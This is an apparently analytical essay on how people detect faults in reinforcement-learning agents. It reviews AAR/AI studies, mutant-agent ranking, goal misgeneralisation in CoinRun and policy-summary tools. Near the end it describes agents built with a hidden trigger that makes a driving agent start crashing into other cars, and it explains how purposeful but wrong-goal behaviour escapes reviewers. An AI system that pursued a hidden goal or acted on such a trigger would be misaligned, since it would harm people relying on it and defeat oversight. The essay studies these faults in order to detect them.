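People in the AAR/AI group submitted 2.1 times as many reports as the others. If their reports had been only as good as the comparison group's, recall would have risen by a factor of about 2.1 at most, because repeated reports don't add to recall. It rose by a factor of 2.9 because the average report also added about 40 per cent more to recall. More of the gain therefore came from the number of reports than from their quality. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that the larger number would be worrying if people had called everything wrong, but they argue that precision would then have fallen, whereas it rose. That is a good argument that people weren't reporting faults indiscriminately, although the evidence for the rise in precision is only moderate.

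The experiment can't show which part of AAR/AI was responsible. The two groups differed only in whether they had AAR/AI, but AAR/AI included extra questions, a rule about the order of work and a box for labels. Any one of these might account for most of the effect. Requiring people to finish one row before starting another could have helped by itself, since it discouraged them from skipping parts of the tree. Khanna and colleagues had noticed in pilot sessions that AAR/AI seemed to make people search more consistently, and they added the labels to encourage this further. They suggest that labelling may have contributed to the result and leave separating the parts to later studies. If the order of work turned out to matter most, a simple checklist might do nearly as well.

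The AAR/AI group also spent significantly longer on both decisions. They may have found some of the additional faults because they looked for longer, which a longer minimum time could also have made them do. Khanna and colleagues say they can't tell whether the added time meant closer scrutiny or wasted effort. A comparison group that had to spend just as long on the tree would help separate the effect of time from the effect of the review. A process that keeps people searching is useful to someone who needs to find faults, but a less demanding one might work too.

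The forms may also have influenced the scores. For every problem, the AAR/AI group wrote about what was wrong, why it had happened and what they would change, while the comparison group wrote a single description. Someone who understood a bug is more likely to mention the decisive detail in three answers than in one. The researchers also used the written answers to work out which place a participant meant when the clicks were ambiguous. Some of the difference in scores could therefore reflect how much people wrote rather than how much they noticed. Khanna and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

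However, the study's design may understate how much a structured review can help. The comparison group also had the tutorial, predicted each purchase before seeing it, and described what the agent had done, which amounts to the first four steps of AAR/AI. The researchers included the prediction questions to get participants actively thinking about the agent's reasoning. The study therefore measured the benefit of the later steps and the stricter order of work. People given the tree without any questions might have done worse than the comparison group.

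### Looking for faults that are known to be there

Participants were looking for problems in a losing agent, and both decisions contained bugs, so the experiment could not measure how often people report faults in a sound decision. This matters particularly for AAR/AI because asking people what to change implies that something needs changing. If the agent had been sound, people who submitted twice as many reports might have raised twice as many false alarms.

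The researchers argue that their instructions were realistic. They did not want to influence what people regarded as a problem, and they refused to confirm whether a suspected bug was real, because a programmer looking for an error in code has nobody to ask either. Participants could mark a problem as "definitely" or "maybe", or change it to "never mind". Both groups had the same expectations, so expectations alone could not explain why one group found more, though the comparison holds only for faulty decisions.

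The researchers also defend showing only part of the tree. They say that if people had explored all of it freely, no two would have seen the same explanation, and that variation would have made the groups hard to compare. They accept that the restriction made the task less realistic. In practice a reviewer would have far more of the tree to read, so both groups would probably have lower recall in the same amount of time.

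Every group had an explanation, so the experiment tests the review process and can't show whether the search tree helped. Accordingly, Khanna and colleagues argue that explanations should come with a process for using them. A group without the tree would not have been a fair comparison, since its members would have had nothing to point to. A better test of the tree would give several groups the same review process and different explanations. The second study by Dodge and colleagues did this on a small scale, but it did not score people's answers against known faults.

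The result also comes from one game and one agent, and the laboratory that invented AAR/AI built the game, the agent and the explanation. Khanna and colleagues call for further studies with other agents, explanations and groups of people. Until then, the experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a structured review helps people find more faults in a small display when they know it contains some.

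### Reviewing a whole game

A game of Tug of War can last 40 rounds, and in each round the agent makes a decision using a separate search tree. Khanna and colleagues chose two decisions they knew were faulty, but someone who wants to know why an agent lost has to work out which decisions to examine. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues (2021) redesigned the software for this task and extended AAR/AI to three levels.

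At the first level, the reviewer looks at charts of the whole game that show the health of the bases, the size of each army in each lane, and the agent's estimated chances of winning with the purchases it considered. The reviewer then notes on a form which moments deserve a closer look. At the second level, the reviewer predicts the agent's move for each selected decision, watches the replay, and describes what happened, much as in the earlier version. A new panel compares the agent's prediction with what the enemy did. The third level is the search tree, where most branches now stay closed until the reviewer opens them.

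The paper illustrates the process with an invented user called Jane, who knows StarCraft 2 and reviews a lost game. From the charts, Jane sees that the agent's bottom base begins to lose health rapidly in round 13 and that the enemy began gaining an advantage there in round 11. In round 11 the enemy bought nine marine-producing buildings for the bottom lane, but the agent had expected it to add a single immortal, the most expensive kind of soldier. The agent made its next purchase in the top lane, although the threat was at the bottom. Jane opens the tree for that decision and finds that the agent gave most of its options a 98 or 99 per cent chance of winning. She concludes that it had underestimated the danger.

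Jane then notices that the agent's estimates begin to swing wildly in round 13. In that round's tree, the agent estimates a 98.7 per cent chance of winning after one purchase and a 0.5 per cent chance after another that differs by one marine. She blames the transition function, but this is only a guess because the leaf evaluation function could also be at fault. Khanna and colleagues attributed a nearly identical jump to the leaf evaluation function. So even in a story written by the system's developers, the user locates a fault without establishing its cause.

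No real users tested the new version, so there is no evidence of how many faults people can find with it or how often they choose the right decisions to examine. The scenario is based on what the researchers found in their trained agent. It shows that the charts and trees can contain the necessary clues, but not that someone who hadn't already seen the answer would notice them. XAITK's *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, a page in an online collection of explanation tools, presents a demonstration video as evidence that the review process can make such software more useful, and says that the benefits "are believed to be domain-independent". The experiment by Khanna and colleagues can't support that belief, because it covered only one game and left out the step of choosing which decisions to review.

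## How the kind and size of a fault affect detection

The experiment by Khanna and colleagues used ten faults in two parts of the agent. By the paper's count, five were transition faults, in which the agent predicted a game state that could not follow from the previous one, and five were evaluation faults, in which it misjudged who would win from a predicted state. The structured review, AAR/AI, helped people find both types. The experiment gives much weaker evidence on whether one type is harder to find or how large a fault must be for people to notice it.

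### A transition fault and an evaluation fault

One transition fault concerned immortals, the most expensive soldiers in Tug of War. In one branch of the agent's tree, the enemy bought its only immortal-producing building. A building produces one soldier per round, so the enemy could have at most one immortal half a minute later, but the predicted state showed two, in neighbouring squares of the bottom lane. A reviewer needed only this branch to see the fault, but had to count the immortals, look up the number of buildings and remember the production rule.

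To find one of the evaluation faults, the reviewer had to compare neighbouring branches that were almost the same. In one, the agent bought one marine-producing building and estimated that it had a more than 99 per cent chance of winning by destroying the enemy's top base. In the next, it bought two and estimated a 0.1 per cent chance of winning, because it predicted that it would lose its own bottom base. One extra marine should hardly change the chance of winning. A reviewer can't look up the correct chance in the rules of the game, so one who read only one of these estimates would have had little reason to object to it.

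AAR/AI roughly tripled recall for both types:

| Type of fault | Recall with AAR/AI | Recall without AAR/AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition | 0.258 | 0.086 | 3.0 |
| Evaluation | 0.208 | 0.075 | 2.8 |

Both differences between the groups were statistically significant. Precision was also higher with AAR/AI (0.122 against 0.078 for transition faults, and 0.100 against 0.068 for evaluation faults), but chance could explain those differences.

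Khanna and colleagues asked whether AAR/AI worked for both types of fault, but did not test whether one type was harder to find than the other. A rough test using their published averages and standard deviations suggests that, in the AAR/AI group, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 0.258 and 0.208 about one time in seven. In the other group, the two figures are almost equal. Even a clearer gap would be hard to generalise from, because the study used only five faults of each type.

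### What each fault required people to compare

The faults within each type also differed a great deal. The researchers had edited nine of the ten to make them easier to see:

| Bug | Type given in the paper | What was wrong | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation | One extra marine turned a near-certain win into a near-certain loss | The expected outcome, from a win to a loss |
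| 2 | Transition | A lane held 21 marines, but its buildings could have produced only four | The number of marines in two squares, to 19 and 2 |
| 3 | Transition | A damaged base regained health | The base's health, to 20 and then 100 |
| 4 | Transition | The enemy had two immortals from one building | The number of immortals in two squares, to one each |
| 5 | Evaluation | The agent expected to win after losing a base | The base's health, to 0 |
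| 6 | Transition | A lane held one marine fewer in one branch than in its neighbours, though nothing in that lane differed | Nothing |
| 7 | Evaluation | The agent expected to win in the bottom lane without buying anything there | The chances of winning, to 76 per cent in the bottom lane and 20 per cent in the top |
| 8 | Evaluation | The enemy had an immortal but no building to produce it | The number of immortals in one square, to one |
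| 9 | Evaluation | The agent expected to lose after destroying an enemy base | The enemy base's health, to 0 |
| 10 | Transition | The agent gave itself a chance of winning after losing a base | The base's health, to 0, and the chance of winning, to 23 per cent |

The types given for bugs 8 and 10 appear to be swapped. Bug 8, an immortal that no building could have produced, is a wrong prediction of the next state and therefore a transition fault. Bug 10 is a wrong estimate of the outcome, much like bug 5, which the paper classes as an evaluation fault. The paper also numbers the two-immortals fault inconsistently, as bug 4 in the text and bug 10 in a caption.

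If the mistake is only in the paper's table, the recall figures for the two types are correct. If the researchers also used the table's labels in their analysis, each figure includes one fault of the other type. The AAR/AI group would still be ahead on both types, because more of its members found each of the ten bugs. But the order of the types could change. In the AAR/AI group, recall would be higher for evaluation faults than for transition faults if recall for bug 10 was more than 12.5 percentage points higher than for bug 8. Before using the figures by type, it would be safer to check the labels in the paper's supplementary documents, which describe the bugs in more detail.

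Another difficulty is that Bugs 1 and 2 were in the same box of the tree. If a volunteer marked that box but described the fault vaguely, the researchers had to decide whether the report referred to the evaluation fault or the transition fault, which they acknowledge was harder than scoring the other bugs.

Where the contradiction lies may affect detection more than which part of the agent is responsible. For bugs 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10, a reviewer who knew the rules could see that something was wrong by reading one branch. Bugs 1, 6 and 7 required comparing branches, and bug 3 required comparing one round with the next. Khanna and colleagues did not group the faults this way, so the published averages can't show whether the contradiction's location affected detection.

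Nobody in the group without AAR/AI found bug 6. To find it, a volunteer had to know that soldiers in one lane never affect the other lane. In three neighbouring branches, the enemy bought three marine-producing buildings in the top lane and the agent bought nothing there. The top lane should therefore have looked the same in all three branches, but in one it held one marine fewer. A volunteer had to recognise that this lane should match across the branches and count the marines in each. Bug 6 was also the only fault that the researchers had not edited, so the difficulty could come from its small size, the comparison it required, or both.

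### Where the faults came from

Several of the ten bugs resemble faults that Lam and colleagues had found in an agent of the same design. The five developers and designers worked together for about four hours over several sessions. They looked mainly at decisions just before a sudden drop in the agent's estimated chance of winning, and at decisions where the estimates varied sharply from one purchase to another. They found the impossible soldiers and the base that regained health, as well as a lane that changed when nothing had happened in it and an estimate that switched from victory in the top lane to victory in the bottom lane after a slight change of purchase.

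Most of these faults had a short, general description, such as "a base gains health", that a script can check for. Lam and colleagues wrote a script for this fault and ran it on every tree from six lost games. In four of the games, the agent's last decision before losing included a prediction that a base would gain health, sometimes by more than 10 per cent. The team suspected that the agent had encountered too few bases with very low health, because late in training it won most of its games. People had to recognise the first example, but the script could then search far more of the trees than they could.

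A fault that breaks no rule is harder for both people and scripts to detect. Damage in Tug of War is partly random, so two identical armies can fight with different results, but the transition function predicts only one result. If that prediction is somewhat wrong, a reviewer can't tell from a single tree. One volunteer in the AAR/AI experiment complained that the agent predicted it would lose three marines and a baneling (an exploding creature) while the enemy lost only one baneling, which "does not seem to add up if it was a fair game". The prediction may have been wrong, or the battle may have been one that could go badly. None of the ten bugs was of this kind, so the recall figures apply only to faults that contradict the rules or another part of the tree.

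### Enlarging faults until people can find them

Khanna and colleagues enlarged the smaller faults to avoid a floor effect, in which a task is so hard that almost everyone fails whatever method they use, leaving too few successes to show which method is better. They accept that the changes probably affected how many people found the faults. The comparison between the two groups is still fair because both saw the same enlarged faults, but the recall figures are less informative about ordinary faults. Reviewers with AAR/AI earned only 23 per cent of the credit for faults that were mostly exaggerated, and they would probably earn less for the same faults at their natural size.

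Some edits did more than enlarge a fault. For bug 9, the researchers set an enemy base's health to zero but left the agent's expectation of defeat unchanged. The agent had presumably made that estimate for a base with some health left. The estimate may have been poor, but the edit partly created the outright contradiction that volunteers saw.

The researchers enlarged similar faults by different amounts and found no sign that the amount affected detection. This is only weak evidence that size is unimportant, because the faults differed in many other ways, nobody saw the same fault at two sizes, and recall in the group without AAR/AI was so low that a pattern would have been hard to see. In the pilot sessions, people often missed faults that had not yet been enlarged, which suggests that size does matter. A direct test would show different people the same fault at different sizes, for example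 a lane with 5, 10 or 21 marines where only 4 are possible.

### Ranking damaged copies of one agent

Another way to study the effect of a fault's size is to make agents that differ by known amounts and see which ones people can tell apart. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) did this in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* by making mutants of a trained agent. They took the idea from mutation testing, in which software engineers put small errors into a program, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and count how many their tests catch.

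The agent played a larger version of noughts and crosses on a 9-by-4 board, in which the first player to get four in a row wins. For each square, its network estimated the chances of a win, a loss and a draw. The agent scored the square as the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, and usually chose one of the highest-scoring squares. After training on 125,000 games, it won 98.2 per cent of its games against a player that moved at random.

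To make a mutant, the researchers copied the network and added a random number to each weight in one layer. The numbers came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. Six layers and four noise levels gave 24 mutants. The researchers kept five, along with the undamaged original, and had each of the six agents play 1,000 games against every other agent to establish the correct order.

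Ten people, including artists, engineers, computer scientists and an English specialist, then had up to two hours each to try to rank the six agents from best to worst. They watched the agents play each other, saw charts of how the agents scored the squares, and answered AAR/AI questions after each game.

| Agent | Noise level and layer | Wins in 5,000 tournament games | Wins against a random player | People who placed it correctly |
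|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 4,470 | 98.2% | 7 of 10 |
| 2 | 0.1, layer 2 | 3,811 | 94.2% | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.1, layer 3 | 2,712 | 92.9% | 3 of 10 |
| 4 | 1, layer 5 | 2,017 | 73.0% | 3 of 10 |
| 5 | 1, layer 4 | 1,474 | 81.4% | 4 of 10 |
| 6 | 1, layer 1 | 503 | 48.0% | 7 of 10 |

The amount of noise is a poor measure of how much damage it does. Agents 4, 5 and 6 all had noise with a standard deviation of 1, but in different layers. Agent 5 still beat the random player four times out of five, while agent 6 played no better than the random player.

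Two of the ten people ranked all six agents correctly, which a person who guessed would do once in 720 attempts. To score the other rankings, the researchers counted how many places each agent was from its correct position and added the six numbers together. The expected total for a random ranking of n agents is

(n² − 1) / 3

which is 35/3, or about 11.7, for six agents. The best agent, for example, is equally likely to land 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 places from the top, so it contributes 2.5 to the total on average. Agents nearer the middle contribute less because they have less far to go.

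In the paper, participants' total ranking errors average 3.8 places. One total seems to be two too low, because the individual errors in the same table add up to 40, not 38. Correcting it would raise the average to 4.0. Either average is about a third of what random guessing would produce. Participants put an average of 2.9 agents in exactly the right place, compared with one for a random ranking. Of the 31 misplacements, 23 were by only one place.

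People ranked the best and worst agents most accurately. One participant who ranked every agent correctly felt confident about the top and bottom but found that "these middle guys are a little fussier". This is partly a result of ranking itself, because the best agent can only be placed too low, while an agent in the middle can be placed too high or too low. The middle would therefore be harder to get right even if the agents were evenly spaced in quality.

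### How small a difference people can see

Dodge and colleagues use the ranking study to introduce the idea of explanation resolution, which is the smallest difference between agents that an explanation lets people see. The term is an analogy with microscopy, where resolution is the shortest distance at which two points can still be seen as separate. People may easily tell a beginner from an expert by watching one game, but two experts may look the same unless an explanation reveals the difference.

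The published rankings show how often people put neighbouring agents in the right order, and the tournament shows how much better one of the two really was:

| Neighbouring agents | Games out of 1,000 won by the better one | People who put them in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 726 | 7 of 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 668 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 and 4 | 526 | 7 of 10 |
| 4 and 5 | 592 | 5 of 10 |
| 5 and 6 | 909 | 9 of 10 |

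Nine of the ten people correctly ordered the pair with the widest gap. For the other pairs, the number of correct answers doesn't clearly follow the size of the gap, though a clear pattern would be surprising with so few people. Someone guessing would order each pair correctly half the time.

The order of agents 4 and 5 also depends on how one measures quality. Agent 4 won more tournament games and beat agent 5 in most of their meetings, but agent 5 did better against the random player. Half the participants ranked agent 5 higher, which the researchers counted as a mistake. If they had based the correct order on results against the random player, the average error would have been 4.2, still far below the error expected by chance, but nobody would have ranked the agents perfectly. When two agents are close in quality, people may disagree about which is better because each has different strengths.

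As a demonstration, Dodge and colleagues calculated the average ranking error for people who used different charts and treated it as a direct measure of explanation resolution. They stress that the study was not designed for such comparisons. The average error also depends on which agents the experimenter chose, a problem that more participants would not solve. The same charts would seem to have better resolution if the six agents differed more in playing strength. A measure closer to a microscope's resolution would be the smallest gap in playing strength at which, say, three out of four people choose the better agent.

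It is also unclear how much the charts contributed, because every participant had them and could also see which agent won each game. The four people who watched many games quickly, including the two with perfect rankings, had an average error of 2. The five who watched fewer games and spent longer on each had an average error of 5.6. One of the two people with perfect rankings saw 34 games, enough to learn a good deal from the results alone. The other said the charts led them to rank agent 3 above agent 4, because agent 3's reasoning made more sense in them. Those two agents were almost equal in direct play, so an explanation ought to be useful for telling them apart. To measure the charts' effect, researchers would need a second group who watched the same games without them.

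### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Noise is easy to add, works on almost any neural network and requires no further training. But Dodge and colleagues doubt that it is realistic. They say that mutants may model random errors fairly well but perhaps not the systematic errors typical of machine learning. Once the noise is added, the mutant's weights are fixed, so it will tend to misjudge the same positions in the same way, but its misjudgments need not have anything in common with one another. A reviewer can notice that such an agent plays badly, yet there may be no fault to describe beyond that. The appendices to *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022) cover several alternatives: agents saved at different stages of training, agents overfitted to particular opponents, and agents with poisoned perception or actions.

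Software engineers have instead collected mistakes that developers really make. In *µPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) gathered 2,787 items from question-and-answer websites and from the records of 43 software projects that use a popular RL library. Two researchers labelled each item independently, then met to settle their disagreements. The resulting taxonomy has 48 types of fault. The most frequent is a badly designed reward (15 cases). Others include a poorly chosen discount factor (seven), a state description that leaves out something important (seven) and too little training (six).

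Some of the faults in the user studies correspond to items on this list. The Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship is an extreme example of a state that omits something important. Lam and colleagues suspected that too little training of the right kind caused several of the Tug of War agent's faults. The list has no clear counterpart for noise in the weights, hint pixels that give away an expert's move, or a decision that someone overrides after the agent has made it.

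These experiments leave badly designed rewards, the most common real fault, largely untested. The closest test is the Pacman experiment by Huber and colleagues, in which the agents had different rewards but none was broken. Reward faults could be particularly hard to find with a search tree. An agent that has learned the wrong goal may still predict the game accurately and estimate its rewards consistently, so its tree may contain no impossible states or contradictory estimates. A reviewer would have to recognise that the agent was pursuing the wrong goal.

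The taxonomy does not show how common each fault is in finished agents. Thomas and colleagues found cases where developers had asked for help or recorded a fix, so somebody had already noticed a problem. The collection therefore leaves out faults that nobody notices, which are the ones reviewers are most needed to find. It also describes mistakes in setting up or training an agent, whereas reviewers see only the resulting agent. The same mistake can produce a useless agent in one training run and a good one in the next.

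Thomas and colleagues deal with this variation when they plant faults. They derived 15 kinds of deliberate change from the taxonomy and built eight of them into a tool called µPRL. The tool introduces a fault before training rather than damaging a finished agent. It trains several pairs of agents, one sound and one faulty, with the same random starting conditions in each pair. A fault counts as detectable only if the faulty agent fails significantly more often in at least half of the pairs, excluding any pair in which the faulty agent did better.

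µPRL, which measures how well automatic tests catch faults, also discards faults that probably have no effect and faults that are trivial. A fault probably has no effect if the faulty agents perform about as well as the sound ones even in the situations used for training. It is trivial if the faulty agents fail in more than 90 per cent of the situations where the sound agents succeed. The tool's detectability rule involves no human judgment, but researchers who study human reviewers could screen faults in a similar way before recruiting anyone. This would help them avoid faults that everybody finds. It would help less with faults that almost nobody finds, since a fault can have a large effect on an agent's results and still be hard to see in an explanation.

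Rachum and colleagues are planning a benchmark that also has faults introduced before training. One of these, the low discount factor, fits a type in the taxonomy, but the benchmark will test AI coding agents, not people.

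## Faults that appear only in some situations

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers made sure that the material reviewers saw contained the fault. Outside an experiment, an agent may behave well for hundreds of episodes (complete runs of its task, such as one game or one drive) and then fail in a rare situation. A reviewer who watches random episodes may well stop before the fault appears.

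### How many episodes a reviewer would have to watch

If a fault is visible in a share p of episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random episodes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A reviewer who watches 50 episodes has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or a little over 39 per cent, of seeing a fault that appears in 1 per cent of episodes. For a 95 per cent chance, the reviewer would have to watch 299 episodes, or 2,995 if the fault appears in one episode in a thousand.

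Someone who has watched 50 episodes without seeing a fault can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only faults that appear in more than about 6 per cent of episodes. Even this assumes that the reviewer recognises a fault whenever it appears. To rule out a fault that appears in 1 per cent of episodes, a reviewer who notices it half the time needs 598 episodes rather than 299. Even that rate may be optimistic, since Khanna's volunteers missed most of the faults.

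The calculation also assumes that the episodes are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet in use. If the reviewer watches the agent only under its training conditions and the fault never appears there, p is zero and no number of episodes will reveal it.

### An agent that looks sound wherever it trained

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced several agents with faults of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. One agent played CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going right looked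 exactly the same. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

Other agents made similar mistakes. One trained in mazes where it earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem instead, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Another trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned its reward by opening chests and each chest used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

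The reward was correct in all these cases, so a reviewer who checked it would have found no error. Whether the gem-seeking agent has a fault depends on whether its designers cared about shape or colour, and its training did not specify which.

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal is also harder to catch than an incompetent one, because it doesn't get stuck or wander. Langosco and colleagues define the difference formally. They compare the probability that an agent pursuing some goal would take a given path with the probability that an unoptimised device would. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low in the new conditions while the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability that a goal-directed agent had produced each path. It was 0.9999 for a sound policy, 0.07 for one that lost its way, and 0.9999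 for one that headed for the wrong place. A reviewer therefore can't tell that an agent is sound just from seeing it move purposefully. The reviewer also has to know what the goal should be and see a situation in which the right goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour.

Developers can make the fault less likely by including such situations in training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels, the CoinRun agent went for it far more often. Training usually maximises the average reward over all levels, so an agent can score almost perfectly while failing in the few levels where two goals require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training that instead minimises the agent's worst expected regret, the amount by which its reward falls short of the best possible. The paper proves that goal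 misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst expected regret. In grid-world experiments, training methods based on regret were more robust than random variation of the levels, though they did not always find the policy that the theory requires.

That work helps prevent the fault, but not find it in a finished agent. To address detection, Rachum and colleagues plan to include several cases of goal misgeneralisation in their benchmark. They also plan to train a traffic-light controller on off-peak traffic and deploy it in the rush hour, again with no error in the code.

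### Choosing clips by the agent's own values

Instead of watching random episodes, a reviewer can watch a policy summary. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the formula by which HIGHLIGHTS, the summary method by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, scores the importance of a state s:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A state's importance is the value of its best action minus the value of its worst. The HIGHLIGHTS program runs the agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of states, replacing the least important one whenever a new state scores higher. The summary shows each chosen state along with the moments around it. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already chosen, which keeps the summary from filling up with near-copies of one scene.

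HIGHLIGHTS can search thousands of episodes that nobody has time to watch, so it can find a rare event if the agent's action values differ sharply there. But it may miss a fault in the values themselves. Suppose an agent like the CoinRun one stands at the edge of a pit, where its value for jumping is 9 and its value for walking on is 0. The importance of that moment is the gap between the two values, which is 9. Later the agent passes a coin that it has learned to ignore. Its action values there range from 8.8 to 9, so the importance is 0.2. The summary will show the agent jumping over pits and leave out the coin.

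These numbers are invented, but the real CoinRun agent's value estimates had the same defect. Across 950 images, Langosco and colleagues found that whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to the value the agent's network assigned to the situation. The estimates did not match the agent's behaviour either. They were highest just before the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. A reviewer shown clips chosen by such estimates could misjudge what the agent is pursuing.

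A summary also depends on how the developer defines importance. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that this definition varies between environments because the possible actions do. *I Don't Think So* (2021) objects that agents of very different ability may act alike at the most important moments, such as reaching a goal or escaping danger, which would make their summaries look alike. The paper proposes showing moments at which two agents disagree, which requires a second agent for comparison.

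### What people inferred from different clips

The choice of clips can mislead people even about an agent that fails all the time. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Frogger, a game in which the player guides frogs across a busy road and then over a river, jumping from log to log, to reach lily pads on the far side. They trained three agents and ran each for 2,000 games:

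| Agent | Design | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Tuned to play well | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | Saw cars from too far away | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | Lost 10,000 points for drowning instead of 200 | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The high-vision agent was so cautious on the road that it kept running out of moves. The fear-water agent never entered the river, so it never reached a lily pad.

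The researchers made 11 kinds of summary. Some showed situations that the agent met often or rarely, or in which its choice of action was consistent or varied. Others showed favourable moments, which the agent valued at least as highly as anything that could follow, or unfavourable ones, which it valued no more than anything that could follow. Some mixed these types, and one showed a single sequence leading from an unfavourable moment to a favourable one. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds each.

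The researchers kept the answers of 77 of the 82 people who took part online. Each person saw six kinds of summary, with the three agents side by side, and believed the agents were human players. Participants said where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, how far it could get and whether it needed help.

No kind of summary gave people an accurate picture of all three agents. Seeing only unfavourable moments made people underrate the best agent. For the high-vision agent, Sequeira and Gervasio compared the places where people thought it needed practice with the places where it died, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no match). Clips of favourable moments scored 0.47, unfavourable ones 0.08, and an equal mixture 0.03. But a more varied summary, with one clip of each of six kinds, left people the least confident and gave them a poor idea of the agents overall.

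People misread the fear-water agent whatever they were shown. They thought it needed practice about equally everywhere, when its difficulty was getting onto the logs. Sequeira and Gervasio blame its monotonous behaviour, which gave the program little to choose from. Their scoring may also have made the answers look worse than they were. They counted the places where an agent died as the places where it needed practice, but this agent died mostly among the cars and never in the river. A participant who correctly named the river would therefore have been marked wrong.

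Sequeira and Gervasio also warn that viewers may extrapolate beyond the clips they see. If a fault is rare, the clips may not show it, and a reviewer may take a summary without failures as evidence that the agent has none.

### Taking the agent somewhere unfamiliar

All these summaries select from what the agent does when acting on its own. A well-trained agent may follow nearly the same route every time, so even the best selection gives little evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, make the agent start from unfamiliar places. Their program runs the agent in its training environment and pauses it at a random moment. A second policy, designed to explore, takes over for a fixed number of steps and moves the agent somewhere it seldom goes. The program then returns control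 to the agent and records what it does. Because the exploring policy uses only ordinary moves, the agent could reach every recorded situation.

Frost and colleagues tested the method with online volunteers and an agent that navigated a grid of rooms. The agent always started in the top-left room in training, but in the test it started in the top-right room and performed poorly. Each volunteer watched ten videos from the training environment. Different groups saw random runs, runs containing the moments when the agent's choice of action was most definite, or runs that began where the explorer had left the agent. The volunteers then picked which of three videos showed the agent's real behaviour in the test, and, in a separate task, predicted whether it would succeed or fail. Those who had seen the explorer's clips did better than the other groups on one of the two tasks.

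The result is modest even though the test favoured the method. The researchers programmed the explorer by hand to cover every reachable position evenly, so it was certain to visit the room that mattered. They expect little benefit when the new conditions include places the agent cannot reach in the training environment, or when the rules of movement change everywhere. The method would not expose the CoinRun fault, because exploring does not change the coin's position.

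A program can also create situations instead of having to reach them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Rupprecht and colleagues, tested on Atari games, in which a generative model produces states that fit an objective set by the user. In principle, the model could produce a state in which a coin has been moved, but it may also produce situations that could never occur.

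### Asking for particular clips

A reviewer who suspects a fault can search for situations that would test the suspicion. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) presents a tool that searches recorded episodes for clips that match a description. In the main example, the agent drives a car on a four-lane motorway. A longer account, *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), adds each participant's scores from the experiment.

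An expert first defines a list of simple statements about a frame of video, such as "the agent is in lane 1" or "the agent is behind another car", and a program marks which are true in each frame. The reviewer uses drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start and end, and can add a condition on what happens in between. The condition can require that something stays constant, changes, or changes into something else.

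The tool translates these choices into linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. Its operators include X ("in the next frame"), F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). A request for clips in which the agent moves from lane 1 to lane 4 while staying behind another car becomes

(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

where ∧ means "and". The search program reads the library forwards until it reaches the end of a matching clip, then backwards to find where the clip begins. Processing a query and producing the video took less than two seconds on average.

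In a first study, 40 people with no special training matched queries to videos or written descriptions. They did better than chance on all six questions and got about 90 per cent right on four of them. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

### A driving agent with a hidden trigger

For the second study, Amitai and colleagues built agents that switched policy when a certain event occurred. One drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to identify the triggers. Eight used ASQ-IT, which returned up to four matching clips at a time and could load more. The other five used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which gave 40 clips in order of importance. The sessions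 lasted about 45 minutes, and everyone thought aloud with a researcher present.

The students had three tasks:

1. **Elimination.** They used their tool to pick the trigger of a different agent, which began to favour the top lane, from a list of four.
2. **Hypothesis generation.** They watched two videos of the crashing agent, were free to suggest several triggers, and explained how they would test them.
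3. **Verification.** They used their tool to test their suggestions and settled on one answer.

An answer unrelated to the trigger earned 0 points, and a partly correct one earned 1. Naming the exact trigger earned 2 points if it was one of several suggestions and 3 if it was the only choice. The final answer had to be a single choice, so nobody could score 2 at that stage.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
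|---|---|---|
| First suggestions included the exact trigger | 2 | 4 |
| Average score for first suggestions | 1.0 | 2.0 |
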